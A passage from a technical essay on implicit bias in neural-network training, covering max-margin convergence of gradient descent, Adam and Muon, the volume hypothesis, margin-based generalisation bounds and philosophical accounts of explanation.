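A simple example is the function w₁w₂x + w₁x, where the second term comes from a skip connection. When both weights are 10, the terms are 100x and 10x, and when both are 1,000, they are 1,000,000x and 1,000x. Keeping only the dominant term gives the homogenised network. Cai and colleagues prove that the margin rises almost steadily and that the direction of the weights converges. If the network's gradient is also continuous and approaches that of the homogenised network, the limit is a KKT point of the homogenised network's margin problem. These results hold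 for gradient descent with any fixed step size, but a larger step size requires a lower loss before the theorem applies.

The result needs a stronger starting assumption than for homogeneous networks. At some point in training, the loss must be so low that every training example's output exceeds the largest possible contribution of the lower-order terms. The homogenised network then also classifies all the data correctly. Cai and colleagues show that suitable weights exist whenever the homogenised network can separate the data, but they prove that training reaches them from zero weights in only one case, a particular two-layer network with skip connections on symmetric, linearly separable data.

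The theorem covers the image-recognition network ResNet-50 if we remove its normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through the network. The homogenised network then has degree 50. The length of the weights grows like (log t)^(1/50), up to constants, which increases by only 1.4% between t = 10⁶ and t = 10¹². Lower-order terms may therefore continue to affect predictions on new inputs throughout any feasible training run.

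The theorem doesn't cover normalisation layers or softmax attention, because their outputs stay bounded however large the network's weights are. In a transformer, the architecture of most language models, attention sets how much each earlier token counts, and softmax turns the attention scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

### State space models and attention

State space models, an alternative to transformers, process a sequence by updating a hidden state with the same weights at every step. In the simplest linear version, the state h becomes Ah + Bx after each input x, and the final output is Ch. For the one-step sequence (1) the output is CB, while for (1, 0, 0) it is CA²B. If all three weights equal 3, the outputs are 9 and 81, so the exponential loss on the shorter sequence is e⁷² times as large as on the longer one.

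Katzhendler, Yehudai and Vardi (2026), in *Implicit Bias in State Space Models and Linear Autoregressive Training*, show that short sequences can determine the limiting direction of training. They give each example an effective degree, which measures how fast the model's output on that example grows along the training path. This can be lower than the degree of the formula for the output, because the leading terms may cancel. The limiting direction is a KKT point of a margin problem in which only the examples with the lowest effective degree must reach a margin of 1. These examples are the shorter sequences when extra steps in a sequence raise its effective degree.

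The theorem assumes that the loss goes to zero, that the direction of the weights converges and that every example has a well-defined effective degree. It makes no direct assumption about the initial weights. It covers linear state space models and linear models that feed their own outputs back as inputs, both trained on the label at the end of a sequence, but practical state space models usually contain non-linear steps.

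*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) studies attention using a task in which a model must find the one earlier token correlated with the last token, then copy the token after that earlier one. All the tokens are random vectors, so the model can't memorise the answers. Standard transformers learned the task, but the paper's theorem is about a simplified attention-only model trained with squared loss.

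A single ReLU neuron can fit its targets with finite weights, but here, with high probability over the data, no finite weights minimise the loss. Softmax gives every token some weight and selects a single token completely only in the limit as the differences between scores go to infinity, so the weights of a successful run must grow without limit. Gonon and colleagues prove that the weights grow logarithmically and that their direction converges to the max-margin solution, which separates the matching token from the others. The proof covers only runs whose loss goes to zero and that meet further technical conditions. It doesn't show that training from a given starting point will produce such a run.

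## How much does the choice of algorithm decide?

Most of the theorems so far concern gradient descent, but developers usually train large language models with Adam or a variant of it. In linear classifiers, changing the algorithm changes which margin training maximises. The effect on deep networks is harder to establish, and some experiments suggest that weights drawn at random repeatedly until they fit the training data can generalise almost as well as trained ones.

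### A margin for every norm

Gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a given Euclidean step length. If we measure length with a different norm, the best direction changes. Steepest descent in a norm ‖·‖ takes the step

w(t+1) = w(t) + ηΔ, where Δ minimises ∇L(w(t))·Δ + ½‖Δ‖²

With the Euclidean norm, Δ is −∇L and we get gradient descent. With the L1 norm, Δ changes only the weight with the steepest slope, which gives coordinate descent, the method behind AdaBoost. With the max norm, which is the largest absolute change in any weight, we get sign descent. Changing all the weights by the same amount gives the same max norm as changing just one by that amount, so every weight moves equally far, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.

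Each norm has its own margin, minᵢ w·xᵢ / ‖w‖, where xᵢ is again the input multiplied by its label. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that on separable data with the exponential loss, steepest descent in any norm brings that norm's margin to its largest possible value. This holds from any starting point, provided the step sizes are bounded and small enough relative to the loss.

The proof is short if the steps are infinitely small. Let the dual norm ‖g‖* be the largest value of g·v over all v with ‖v‖ = 1. The weights then move at speed ‖∇L‖*, and the loss falls at the rate ‖∇L‖*². Let γ be the largest possible margin and v a vector of norm 1 that attains it. Then

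−∇L·v = Σᵢ e^(−w·xᵢ) v·xᵢ ≥ γL

so ‖∇L‖* is at least γL. It follows that log(1/L) grows at the rate ‖∇L‖*²/L, which is at least γ times the speed of the weights. Every w·xᵢ is at least log(1/L), so as the weights grow, the margin approaches γ.

The theorem determines the direction of the weights only if a single direction attains the largest margin. This is always true for the Euclidean norm, but under other norms several directions can tie.

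### Two algorithms that disagree

On the earlier two examples, x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0, 10), gradient descent tends to the direction (1, 0.1). Both components of the negative gradient are always positive, so sign descent increases both weights by the same amount at every step. From zero weights it moves along (1, 1), and from any other starting point its direction tends to (1, 1).

The margin in the max norm is the smaller of w₁ and 10w₂, divided by the larger of |w₁| and |w₂|. It can't exceed 1, and (1, 1) reaches 1, as the theorem requires. But (1, s) also reaches 1 for every s between 0.1 and 1, including the limit of gradient descent. The theorem doesn't determine which of these directions sign descent converges to, so we had to follow its path to find out.

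On the new point (1, −2), the direction (1, 1) gives 1 − 2 = −1 and (1, 0.1) gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the two classifiers assign different labels. Gradient descent predicts the same label as sign descent at first, because the second weight grows faster, but its prediction changes at about t = 2. Coordinate descent converges to the same direction as gradient descent, because (1, 0.1) is the only direction that maximises the L1 margin.

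Neither label is right in general. Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024) note in *Flavors of Margin* that when many features are irrelevant, preferring a small L1 norm can suit the problem better than preferring a small Euclidean norm. We would need similar knowledge of the data to choose between (1, 1) and (1, 0.1).

There is no comparable theorem for squared loss. Gradient descent finds the solution nearest its starting point in the Euclidean norm, but steepest descent in another norm need not find the nearest solution in that norm. Gunasekar and colleagues tested a linear model with inputs (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 0) and targets 1 and 10, using the norm (Σ|wⱼ|^(4/3))^(3/4). The solution depended on the step size, and even infinitely small steps did not lead to the nearest one. With squared loss the weights stop at a finite point, so the early steps still affect which solution they reach.

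With some algorithms, the early steps have a lasting effect even under the exponential loss. AdaGrad, for example, divides each weight's gradient by the square root of the sum of that weight's past squared gradients. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that on separable data this sum stays finite if the step size is small enough. The first gradients' share of the sum therefore never shrinks to zero, and the limiting direction, where it exists, can depend on the starting weights and the step size.

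### Adam and Muon on homogeneous networks

Tsilivis and colleagues extended the theorem on steepest descent to homogeneous networks, including ReLU networks. As in Lyu and Li's result for gradient descent, a smoothed version of the algorithm's own margin never falls once the loss is low enough. Any limiting direction is also a KKT point of the corresponding margin problem, though not necessarily its optimum. The result again assumes infinitely small steps.

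Adam is not exactly a form of steepest descent. For each weight, it keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and it changes the weight by

−η m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient stays nearly constant, m/√v is close to 1 or −1, and Adam behaves like sign descent.

Muon treats each layer's weights as a matrix. It averages recent gradients, takes the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ of the average, and replaces every singular value with 1, so the update is proportional to UVᵀ. Apart from the averaging, this is steepest descent in the spectral norm with steps rescaled to a fixed length.

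In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) prove that if the weights converge in direction, the limit is a KKT point of a margin-maximisation problem whose norm depends on the optimiser. Adam's is the max norm, and Muon's is the largest spectral norm of any layer. They assume infinitely small steps, two classes and a loss with an exponential tail. The limiting network must also have a positive margin on every training example.

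Two other conditions exclude many real training runs. The network's output must be differentiable in its weights, which rules out ReLU but allows its square. The learning rate also can't be constant. It must fall faster than t^(1/k − 1), where k is the degree of homogeneity, but slowly enough that its sum over time is infinite. For a network with three layers, it must fall faster than t^(−2/3). A rate of 1/t meets both requirements for every k above 1.

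The proof for Adam sets ε to zero. With a positive ε, the gradients eventually become much smaller than ε, so Adam divides every gradient by nearly the same constant and behaves like gradient descent. Earlier proofs kept ε and therefore showed that Adam favours a large Euclidean margin. In real runs ε usually stays negligible, so Gronich and Vardi consider the version without it more realistic.

These results also leave out weight decay, which the popular variant AdamW applies at every step. Xie and Li showed in 2024 that when AdamW converges on a smooth loss, its limit satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the loss while keeping every weight within a fixed range. The weights then stay finite, so the theory of limiting directions doesn't apply.

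### Adam's dependence on the learning rate

Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, show that the condition on the learning rate is more than a technicality. They consider rates proportional to t^α, again with ε = 0 and infinitely small steps, and find three regimes whose boundaries depend on k:

| Degree k | Max-norm margin | Max-norm margin under an extra condition | No fixed margin |
|---|---|---|---|
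| 1 | α < 0 | 0 to 0.5 | α > 0.5 |
| 2 | α < −0.5 | −0.5 to 0 | α > 0 |
| 3 | α < −0.67 | −0.67 to −0.17 | α > −0.17 |
| 10 | α < −0.9 | −0.9 to −0.4 | α > −0.4 |

The extra condition is that the direction of the gradient converges to a vector with no zero entries. A constant learning rate has α = 0, so it falls in the last column for any network with more than two layers.

The regimes differ because Adam's averages cover a fixed stretch of time. When the learning rate falls quickly, the weights change so slowly that recent gradients are nearly equal, and m/√v is close to ±1 for the weights with the largest gradients. With a constant rate in a deep network, the gradients would shrink much faster than the averages can.

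Adam keeps a share β of v at each step, so v can shrink by at most a factor of β per step, and √v by at most a factor of √β. Adam's updates get smaller when the gradients shrink faster than √v, which slows progress, and larger when the gradients shrink more slowly, which speeds it up. The loss therefore ends up falling at about the same rate as √v. With the common setting β = 0.999, the loss halves about every 1,400 steps, whatever the learning rate.

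In this regime, the influence of early gradients on v never fades, as in AdaGrad. Apart from a common factor, √v converges to a fixed vector that depends on the whole training run. From then on, Adam acts like gradient descent with a different step size for each weight and maximises a weighted Euclidean margin. For a linear model trained on the single example (1, 2), equal weighting leads to the direction (1, 2). If the margin's norm counts the square of the second weight four times as heavily as the square of the first, the direction is (2, 1).

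Gronich and Vardi ask whether any function R(w) could predict which solution Adam reaches in every run. They study linear networks with one neuron per layer and the exponential loss, and show that changing only the starting weights can move the limiting direction continuously. Any R that predicted all these limits would have to be constant. For wider linear networks, they rule out every non-trivial convex R, including all squared norms. Like Vardi and Shamir's result for a single ReLU neuron, these results rule out a description that ignores the training run, but they don't imply that Adam's solutions generalise badly.

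### When Muon acts like gradient descent

Computing singular values is expensive, so practical versions of Muon approximate the step from UΣVᵀ to UVᵀ. They divide the gradient matrix by its length plus a constant ε, usually 10⁻⁷, and apply a polynomial to its singular values five times:

p(s) = 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

This brings most singular values fairly close to 1. But when the gradient is at least a thousand times smaller than ε, its singular values are still tiny after the division, and only the first term of p matters much. Five rounds then multiply every singular value by about 3.4445⁵, or 485, so the update is nearly a multiple of the gradient, as in gradient descent.

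Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, prove that practical Muon converges to the same direction as gradient descent for linear classifiers on separable data. This direction maximises the margin in the Frobenius norm, which is the Euclidean norm of the matrix's entries. Earlier work had shown that Muon with exact singular values maximises the spectral margin. The new theorem requires a fixed ε above zero, a fixed number of rounds and a small enough constant step size. It covers the logistic loss with or without momentum, but the exponential loss only without momentum.

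The theorem requires a step size too small for practical training. For the logistic loss and inputs of length at most 1, the default settings require it to be below about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ without momentum, and far lower with the default momentum. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the result may also hold for larger steps. Even then, with the default ε, Muon's updates become nearly proportional to the gradient only once the gradient's length has fallen to about 10⁻¹⁰, and while it is much larger they are closer to UVᵀ. The theorem therefore identifies the limit of training, but that limit may be a poor guide to where an ordinary run stops.

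Setting ε to zero doesn't always restore the spectral margin. Suppose the only training example, after multiplication by its label, is a matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Gradient descent keeps the diagonal weights in the ratio 2 to 1, while exact Muon makes them equal. Starting from zero with ε = 0, five rounds of the polynomial above give a ratio of 0.62 to 1, so the smaller entry of the input gets the larger weight, and the resulting direction maximises neither margin.

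The practical polynomial raises small singular values quickly, but they never settle at 1, so more rounds don't always help. With a gentler polynomial, 1.5s − 0.5s³, they do converge to 1. Wu and colleagues prove that Muon with this polynomial regains the spectral margin if the number of rounds grows logarithmically during training, even with a fixed positive ε. For the practical polynomial, their guarantee also requires ε to change with the gradient.

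### Noise in the gradients

Random noise in the algorithm can also influence the solution. For linear classifiers on separable data, it doesn't change the limiting direction, as Nacson and colleagues proved for SGD with small enough steps. In other models it can lead training to flatter solutions, but only if it persists after the model fits the data. Ordinary SGD can't leave a solution where every example's loss is at its minimum, because both the gradient and the noise are zero there. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) therefore studies SGD with random changes to the labels, which keep the noise from disappearing. In its experiments, each label flips with probability 0.2, and training starts from weights that fit every training example but generalise poorly. Training recovered the accuracy of ordinary SGD from a random start when those weights came from full-batch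 gradient descent, and got within 1% of it when they came from a deliberately harmful starting point. Liu and colleagues' ResNet18, by contrast, stayed near its bad starting point under plain SGD. The recovery depended on the added label noise, so it doesn't show that the usual noise of small batches has the same effect.

### Fitting the data by guessing

The volume hypothesis is the claim that most weight settings that fit the data generalise well, so good generalisation need not depend on which of them the optimiser selects. The simplest way to test this is to find weights without an optimiser. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used a method they called guess and check, in which they redrew all the weights at random until the network classified every training example correctly.

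The experiments used LeNet, a small image-recognition network with a little over 10,000 weights, to separate two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10. Training sets had between 2 and 32 examples, and the test set had 10,000. Guessing becomes impractical beyond 32 training examples. If random networks labelled each image by coin flip, fitting 32 examples would take about four billion guesses.

The guessed networks reached about the same test accuracy as networks trained with SGD. The same architecture can fit the training set and still misclassify 10,000 test images, so fitting the training set did not guarantee this result. Accuracy also improved with width.

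The similarity depends on how we compare the networks. Chiang and colleagues rescaled each layer's weights to a fixed length, computed the training loss and compared only networks with similar losses. Without this matching, SGD would have done much better than guessing, because most guessed networks have a higher loss. When the weights have a fixed length, a low loss requires a large normalised margin, so matching on loss removes much of any advantage that SGD gets from increasing the margin. The experiment suggests that SGD's solutions are typical of those with the same normalised loss, but not that they are typical of all solutions that fit the training data.

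Chiang and colleagues also trained networks on more examples using random local searches without gradients, and these networks generalised about as well as those trained with SGD. They acknowledge that this doesn't directly support the volume hypothesis, since a local search may have biases of its own.

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) repeated the guessing experiment at the same small scale and came to the opposite conclusion. Guessed networks generalised worse than those trained with SGD, and greater width improved generalisation with SGD but not with guessing. The paper attributes the earlier agreement between guessing and SGD to how Chiang and colleagues initialised the networks and normalised the loss.

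Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, estimated how much of the weight space gives each combination of training and test performance for small fully connected networks that learned to separate points on spirals. Among the weight settings with no training errors, those with very high test accuracy took up the largest volume, and this accuracy was higher in deeper networks.

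### Why guessing can work

A short calculation shows when random fitting should generalise. Let p be the share of all weight settings that compute the correct function. A setting with an error rate above e fits n random examples with probability at most (1 − e)ⁿ, which is below e^(−en) if we write the base of natural logarithms in the usual way. On average, then, bad settings that fit the data take up at most this share of the weight space. The correct settings always fit, so the probability that random fitting returns a bad network is at most

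exp(−n × error rate) / p

This is small once the error rate is clearly above log(1/p)/n. For example, if p is 2^(−1,000), then log(1/p) is 693, and with 10,000 examples a randomly chosen fit almost certainly has an error rate below 8%. Finding such a fit by random guessing could take around 2^1,000 guesses, so we would still need an optimiser, even if it played no part in making the fit good.

The calculation resembles the countable-hypothesis bound, with log(1/p) in place of description length. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) use similar reasoning to argue that volume is not the basic explanation. Random fitting works when the architecture gives simple functions a large share of the weight space and the correct function is simple. So whether good solutions occupy most of the volume depends on the task as well as the network.

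Madhow and Wang in effect estimate p for ReLU networks. Suppose a network of width w and depth d computes the correct function, and a larger network of width W and depth D contains a copy of it. The spare neurons must barely affect the copy, so the connections from them into it have to be close to zero. But the spare neurons' own incoming weights can take almost any value. Only about wWD of the roughly W²D weights need particular values, so a single small network corresponds to an enormous volume of large ones. Their bound, wdWD/n, has an extra factor of d because the effects of small weight changes can grow from layer to layer.

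They also let an adversary corrupt m of the n training labels by a limited amount, but still require the network to fit all n. The bound becomes W(wD + m)d/n, ignoring logarithms and constants. If 5% of the labels are wrong and W is 100, the term with m is at least 5 however much data there is, so the bound is vacuous. It is informative only when the fraction of bad labels is small compared with 1/W.

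### Width hurts and depth helps

The volume hypothesis can also fail. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander et al., 2025) studies matrix factorisation, where a model multiplies several weight matrices to fill in the missing entries of a table. It proves that random fitting generalises worse as the matrices get wider and better as their number grows.

A two-by-two table shows why. Suppose the first row is 2, 1 and the second row is 1 followed by a missing entry. If the rows are proportional, which is the simplest pattern, the missing entry is 0.5.

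With two weight matrices of width 1, the table is a column multiplied by a row, so its rows are always proportional. Any weights that fit the three known entries give 0.5 for the fourth. With width W, each entry is a sum of W random products. As W grows, with suitable scaling, the four entries become more like independent Gaussian variables. Fitting three of them then gives almost no information about the fourth, so random fitting fills it with little more than noise.

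Depth has the opposite effect. When we multiply many random matrices of fixed width, one singular value usually becomes much larger than the others, so the rows of the product become nearly proportional. Random fitting then tends to give a missing entry close to 0.5. This helps only if the rows of the true table are also nearly proportional.

Gradient descent can generalise well even when the matrices are wide. Gunasekar and colleagues describe evidence that, when the table is a product of two matrices and training uses very small starting weights and steps, gradient descent favours tables with a low nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. In our example, this norm is lowest when the missing entry is 0.5. Here the bias towards simple solutions comes from the optimiser rather than the wide architecture.

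The result is consistent with Madhow and Wang, whose bound also becomes vacuous if the width grows while the number of examples stays fixed. But matrix factorisation without activation functions is much simpler than a deep network, so we can't assume that width harms random fitting in general.

### Does more data close the gap?

Pakman and colleagues suggest that the experiments disagree because they used different amounts of data. SGD did better in the 2024 guessing experiment, which used at most 32 examples. Yang and colleagues used much larger training sets and estimated volumes with methods from molecular physics. In many of their models, most solutions that fit the data generalised as well as those from carefully tuned SGD, or better, though in one case their advantage over SGD disappeared when the network was wide enough.

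Pakman and colleagues studied the range between them by training small convolutional networks on 30, 300 and 600 images from all ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). The three networks had between 75,958 and 151,862 weights, each restricted to +1 or −1.

Guessing would not have worked at this size, so they estimated how many weight settings had each combination of training and test accuracy. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which moves through weight space by flipping a few weights at a time. It favours combinations that are rare according to its current estimate, which it updates as it goes. This lets it measure counts that differ by many orders of magnitude. The longest run took 645 hours.

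The table gives test accuracy averaged over the three networks. The figures for random fitting are the most common accuracies among networks with no training errors. The gradient-based runs used Adam, adapted to binary weights.

| Dataset and training examples | Random fitting | Gradients, full batch | Gradients, small batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 29.6% | 57.8% | 53.4% |
| MNIST, 300 | 68.6% | 82.0% | 79.6% |
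| MNIST, 600 | 75.0% | 87.7% | 83.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 32.5% | 57.9% | 55.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 61.9% | 75.6% | 71.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.0% | 75.7% | 76.0% |

Gradient-based training did better than random fitting in every case, but its advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. From 30 to 300 examples, the gap narrowed for all 12 combinations of network and training method. From 300 to 600, it narrowed for eight and widened for four, though some of these changes were small compared with the variation between runs.

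The trend also depends on how we measure the advantage. On MNIST, the gap in percentage points halved between 30 and 600 training examples, but random fitting went from making about 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training to making twice as many. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4. So the evidence that the difference in accuracy shrinks is stronger than the evidence that the optimiser is becoming irrelevant.

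Full-batch training had higher average accuracy in 16 of the 18 cases, which suggests that the advantage of gradients did not come from small-batch noise either.

The networks with more data also clustered more tightly around their most common test accuracy, as we would expect if each new example ruled out more of the unusual solutions. We don't know whether the remaining gap would close at 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. Networks with continuous weights may behave differently, and nobody has measured these volumes for networks close to the size of a modern language model.

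## What do we understand once we know which solution is found?

For linear classifiers on separable data, we know that gradient descent converges to the max-margin direction. To explain why the classifier works on new data, we also need a generalisation bound and a fact about the data. How much the optimiser contributes to generalisation in large networks is still unsettled.

### From a wide margin to low error

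The full argument has three parts. Gradient descent approaches the direction with the largest margin. The data allow that margin to be large. A linear classifier with a large margin on enough training examples makes few mistakes on new ones.

The link between margin and error is a theorem. Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor proved the first version in 1999, and Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, proved one that matches a known lower bound up to a constant factor. Suppose that every input has length at most 1 and that w has length 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, if w classifies all of them with a margin above γ, then its error rate on new data satisfies

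R(w) ≤ c (log(eγ²n)/(γ²n) + log(e/δ)/n)

Here e is the base of natural logarithms and c is a constant that Larsen and Schalburg do not calculate. The bound holds simultaneously for every direction w and every γ between 1/√n and 1, and the number of features does not appear in it.

For 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the expression in brackets takes these values:

| Margin γ | γ²n | Bound if c were 1 |
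|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4,500 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 500 | 1.5% |
| 0.03 | 45 | 10.7% |
| 0.01 | 5 | 52% |

Since c is unknown, the table shows how the bound depends on the margin, not what it guarantees.

The margin matters in the proof because, if every training example lies well away from the boundary, we can describe the classifier roughly without changing how it labels those examples. Larsen and Schalburg build on a method that randomly projects the weights and inputs into k dimensions, then rounds the projected weights to a grid. With k of order 1/γ², up to logarithms, the errors this introduces are usually smaller than the margin. The number of grid points grows exponentially with k, so its logarithm is of order k. We can then use the counting argument for a finite class of classifiers. For a classifier that makes no training mistakes, this argument gives an error of order k/n, which is about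 1/(γ²n).

A more general version of the bound allows a share p of the training examples to have a margin of γ or less. It adds p and a term of order √(p log(e/p)/(γ²n)) to the bound. If 1% of 50,000 examples have a margin below 0.1, the bound is about 3.5% with c = 1. If one of those examples has a margin of 0.01, a bound based on the smallest margin would be 52%. The largest minimum margin, which gradient descent approaches, therefore doesn't always give the smallest bound.

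Like the earlier bounds, this one holds no matter how we found the classifier. By the convergence theorem, we also know before training that if some linear classifier separates the training set with margin γ, gradient descent will eventually find one whose margin is nearly as large.

### The margin comes from the data

The algorithm does not guarantee that a wide margin exists. Suppose we have 50,000 inputs of length 1. Each has a component of size 0.3 along a shared direction u, with a sign that matches its label (+1 or −1). The rest of each input lies along a private direction, orthogonal to u and to every other private direction. The max-margin classifier puts almost all of its weight on u and has a margin of 0.30.

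If we replace the labels with coin flips, and exactly half of them still match the direction of the shared component, the data remain separable because a classifier can use each private direction to memorise one label. But u no longer helps, and the largest margin falls to 0.95/√50,000, or 0.0043. This is below 1/√n, so the bound guarantees nothing, as it should, because the labels of new examples are coin flips too.

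The two datasets have the same inputs, and gradient descent converges to the max-margin direction on both. We get a bound of 0.2% on one and no bound on the other entirely because their labels relate to the inputs differently.

Real data can fall between these extremes. For Shamir's handwritten fours and sevens, with a largest margin of 0.0187, the bound is about 64% even with c = 1, although the test error was below 2%. We would need about 2.2 million images to bring the bound down to 1% at this margin. The argument is valid, but in this form it doesn't explain the low test error. A version that tolerates some small margins may come closer.

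### Why should short weight vectors suit images?

Maximising the margin is the same as finding the shortest weight vector that meets the margin constraints. Many researchers suspect that SGD also tends to find low-norm functions in deep networks. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, find this plausible but object that it leaves open the main question of why such functions generalise well.

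The philosophers of science Batterman and Woodward conjecture that SGD does well on images because the functions it finds match the structure of images. SGD tends to find functions of low norm, which are relatively smooth. In images, neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, except at the edges of objects. In the 1990s, Ruderman and Bialek also found that the contrast in their photographs of trees, rocks and a stream followed a power law, so its statistics looked much the same at every resolution.

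They add that few pictures are ambiguous. We rarely see an animal halfway between a cat and a dog, so most images lie far from the boundary between the two classes.

If they are right, networks should do worse on data without this structure. Batterman and Woodward cite evidence that methods based on decision trees outperform networks on tabular data, which lacks the strong correlations between neighbouring values that images have. But tables differ from images in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothness.

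Other evidence concerns which statistics of the images matter. Stephan Wojtowytsch and collaborators turned MNIST digits into black-and-white images and measured how often two pixels at a fixed separation were both white, then did the same for groups of three pixels. The three-pixel statistics distinguished the digits better. Refinetti and colleagues experimented with artificial versions of CIFAR that reproduced only some of its statistics. Their results suggest that networks learn first from averages and pairwise correlations, and later from more complex patterns. This evidence supports the claim that networks use the structure of images, but it doesn't show that they succeed because of a preference for low norm.

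The smoothness argument also has a gap, because smooth images don't guarantee a smooth classifier. Brightness changes slowly from pixel to pixel in a smooth image, whereas a smooth classifier's output changes slowly from image to image. Labels could still depend on tiny differences between smooth images. The observation that few images are ambiguous is closer to the assumption a margin bound requires, because it concerns how far images lie from the boundary.

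The success of a preference for low norm depends on the data, even if we treat the preference as a smaller effective class of functions. One reply to Batterman and Woodward is that a theory of function classes can then account for the preference without discussing the data. They answer that the same network, with the same preference, can fit both real and random labels. It presumably needs a function of much higher norm for the random ones. In the example with 50,000 inputs, the shortest vector that meets the margin constraints has length 3.3 with the true labels and 234 with the random ones. Batterman and Woodward conclude that no ranking of hypotheses by simplicity can be right for every kind of data.

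### What a guarantee leaves out

A characterisation identifies a particular classifier, or at least a small set of candidates, so we can work out more of its properties than we could from a bound, which applies to every classifier with the right measurements.

Once we know which solution training finds, we can predict how it would change with the tail of the loss or with the optimiser. Gronich and Vardi showed the effect of the optimiser for Adam and Muon. We can't predict these changes from a generalisation bound. We would have to train the new classifier, measure it and calculate the bound again.

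Low error does not guarantee robustness. Classifiers often change their answer after a small, deliberate change to the input. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) uses the margin problem to prove that this happens in a class of ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The data form k clusters in d dimensions. Each cluster has one label and a centre at distance √d from the origin, and the centres are nearly orthogonal.

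Frei and colleagues first prove that with about k(log d)² training examples, every KKT point of the margin problem has low error on new data, however wide the network is. For 25 tight clusters and d = 10,000, that is about 2,100 examples. So in this setting, a KKT point has low error even if it doesn't have the largest margin.

They then prove that all these networks are fragile. If both labels are common, an alteration of order √(d/k) changes the label the network assigns to almost any input. The same alteration, apart from its sign, works for almost every input and for every KKT point. It moves the input along the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label.

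A linear classifier shows where the fragility comes from. Let its weights be the sum of yⱼμⱼ/d over all k clusters, where μⱼ is the centre of cluster j and yⱼ is its label, +1 or −1. If the centres are exactly at right angles, the output at each centre equals its label. But the weights have length √(k/d), so moving an input from a centre by √(d/k) in the worst direction brings the output to zero. For 25 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, that distance is 20, while the centres are 141 apart.

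A more robust network has one neuron for each cluster, with incoming weights 4μⱼ/d, a bias of −2 and an outgoing weight of yⱼ. At a centre, the matching neuron outputs 4 − 2 = 2 and the others are inactive. The active neuron's weights have length 4/√d, or 0.04, so a change to the input must have length at least 50 to bring the output to zero. The linear classifier is easier to fool because the effects of small movements along every centre add up in its output. Frei and colleagues show that the networks that gradient descent approaches have the same weakness, even though they are not linear.

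Both the fragile and the robust networks have very low error. A bound on the error could be valid and tight for both, and we still wouldn't know which one training produces. To predict the fragility, Frei and colleagues had to know what the solution looks like.

The KKT conditions also make the weights a weighted sum of gradients, each from one training example, so the weights contain information about the training data. Vardi describes work that used this relation to reconstruct training examples from a trained network. *ImpMIA* (2025) uses it to infer whether a given example was in the training set, and reports that this also works on architectures the theorem doesn't cover.

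Predictions about the limit may not hold for a network whose training stops early. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study two ReLU neurons trained on the points −1 and 1, which have opposite labels. In the limit the boundary is at zero, which is the most robust position because it is as far as possible from both points. Training approaches this limit very slowly. Once each neuron responds to only one of the points, the boundary after t steps of size 1 lies at about C/log t, where C depends on the weights at that time. If C = 1, the boundary is still 0.07 from zero after a million steps and 0.04 after a trillion.

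### Explaining and justifying

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), Woodward argues that to explain an outcome is to show how it would have been different if certain factors had been different.

We can use the max-margin theorem to work out which changes to training would affect the direction a linear classifier converges to. Starting from other weights would have given the same limit, and so would slightly moving an example that lies far from the boundary. Moving a support vector could have changed the limit, as could using a loss with a heavier tail or a different optimiser.

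The theorem explains test error less well. In Lyu and Li's long MNIST run, test accuracy was no worse when the margin was much smaller, so by Woodward's standard the margin's growth doesn't explain the accuracy. The theorem on homogeneous networks also doesn't explain why Liu and colleagues' two starting points led to such different test accuracy.

A generalisation bound implies that if we had drawn another training set from the same distribution, the result would almost certainly have satisfied the bound too. It also shows how the guarantee would change with more data or a wider margin. But the guarantee is only an upper limit on the error, and when that limit is far above the actual error, lowering it need not change the error.

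Bounds are better suited to justification. Sterkenburg (2024) argues in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* that if we want reliable learning, we have a reason to prefer a simple class of models, because simple classes have better guarantees. But the guarantee is typically that the learned model will be almost as good as the best one in the chosen class. If the true boundary is a circle and we allow only straight lines, a classifier that is wrong 40% of the time may meet that guarantee. Prior knowledge about the problem therefore limits how simple the class should be.

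In a 2025 sequel with the same main title, Sterkenburg describes a second benefit, which he calls "what-you-see-is-what-you-get". When uniform convergence holds, the training error is close to the population error, so a poor choice of class shows up as a high training error. The margin bound has a similar benefit. We can measure the margins on the training set to see whether the bound gives a useful guarantee, so we don't have to assume that wide margins are common in real problems.

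Sterkenburg and the critics of low-norm explanations are therefore addressing different problems. We can be justified in trusting a classifier with a wide margin without knowing why the data allowed a wide margin, which is what Batterman and Woodward want to know.

The 95% in a typical generalisation bound is the probability, before we collect the data, that the bound will hold, not the probability that the particular classifier we ended up with has a low error. Sterkenburg notes that moving from one to the other takes a further argument, for instance that we would rarely go wrong if we always relied on such bounds.

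### What should a theory of deep learning deliver?

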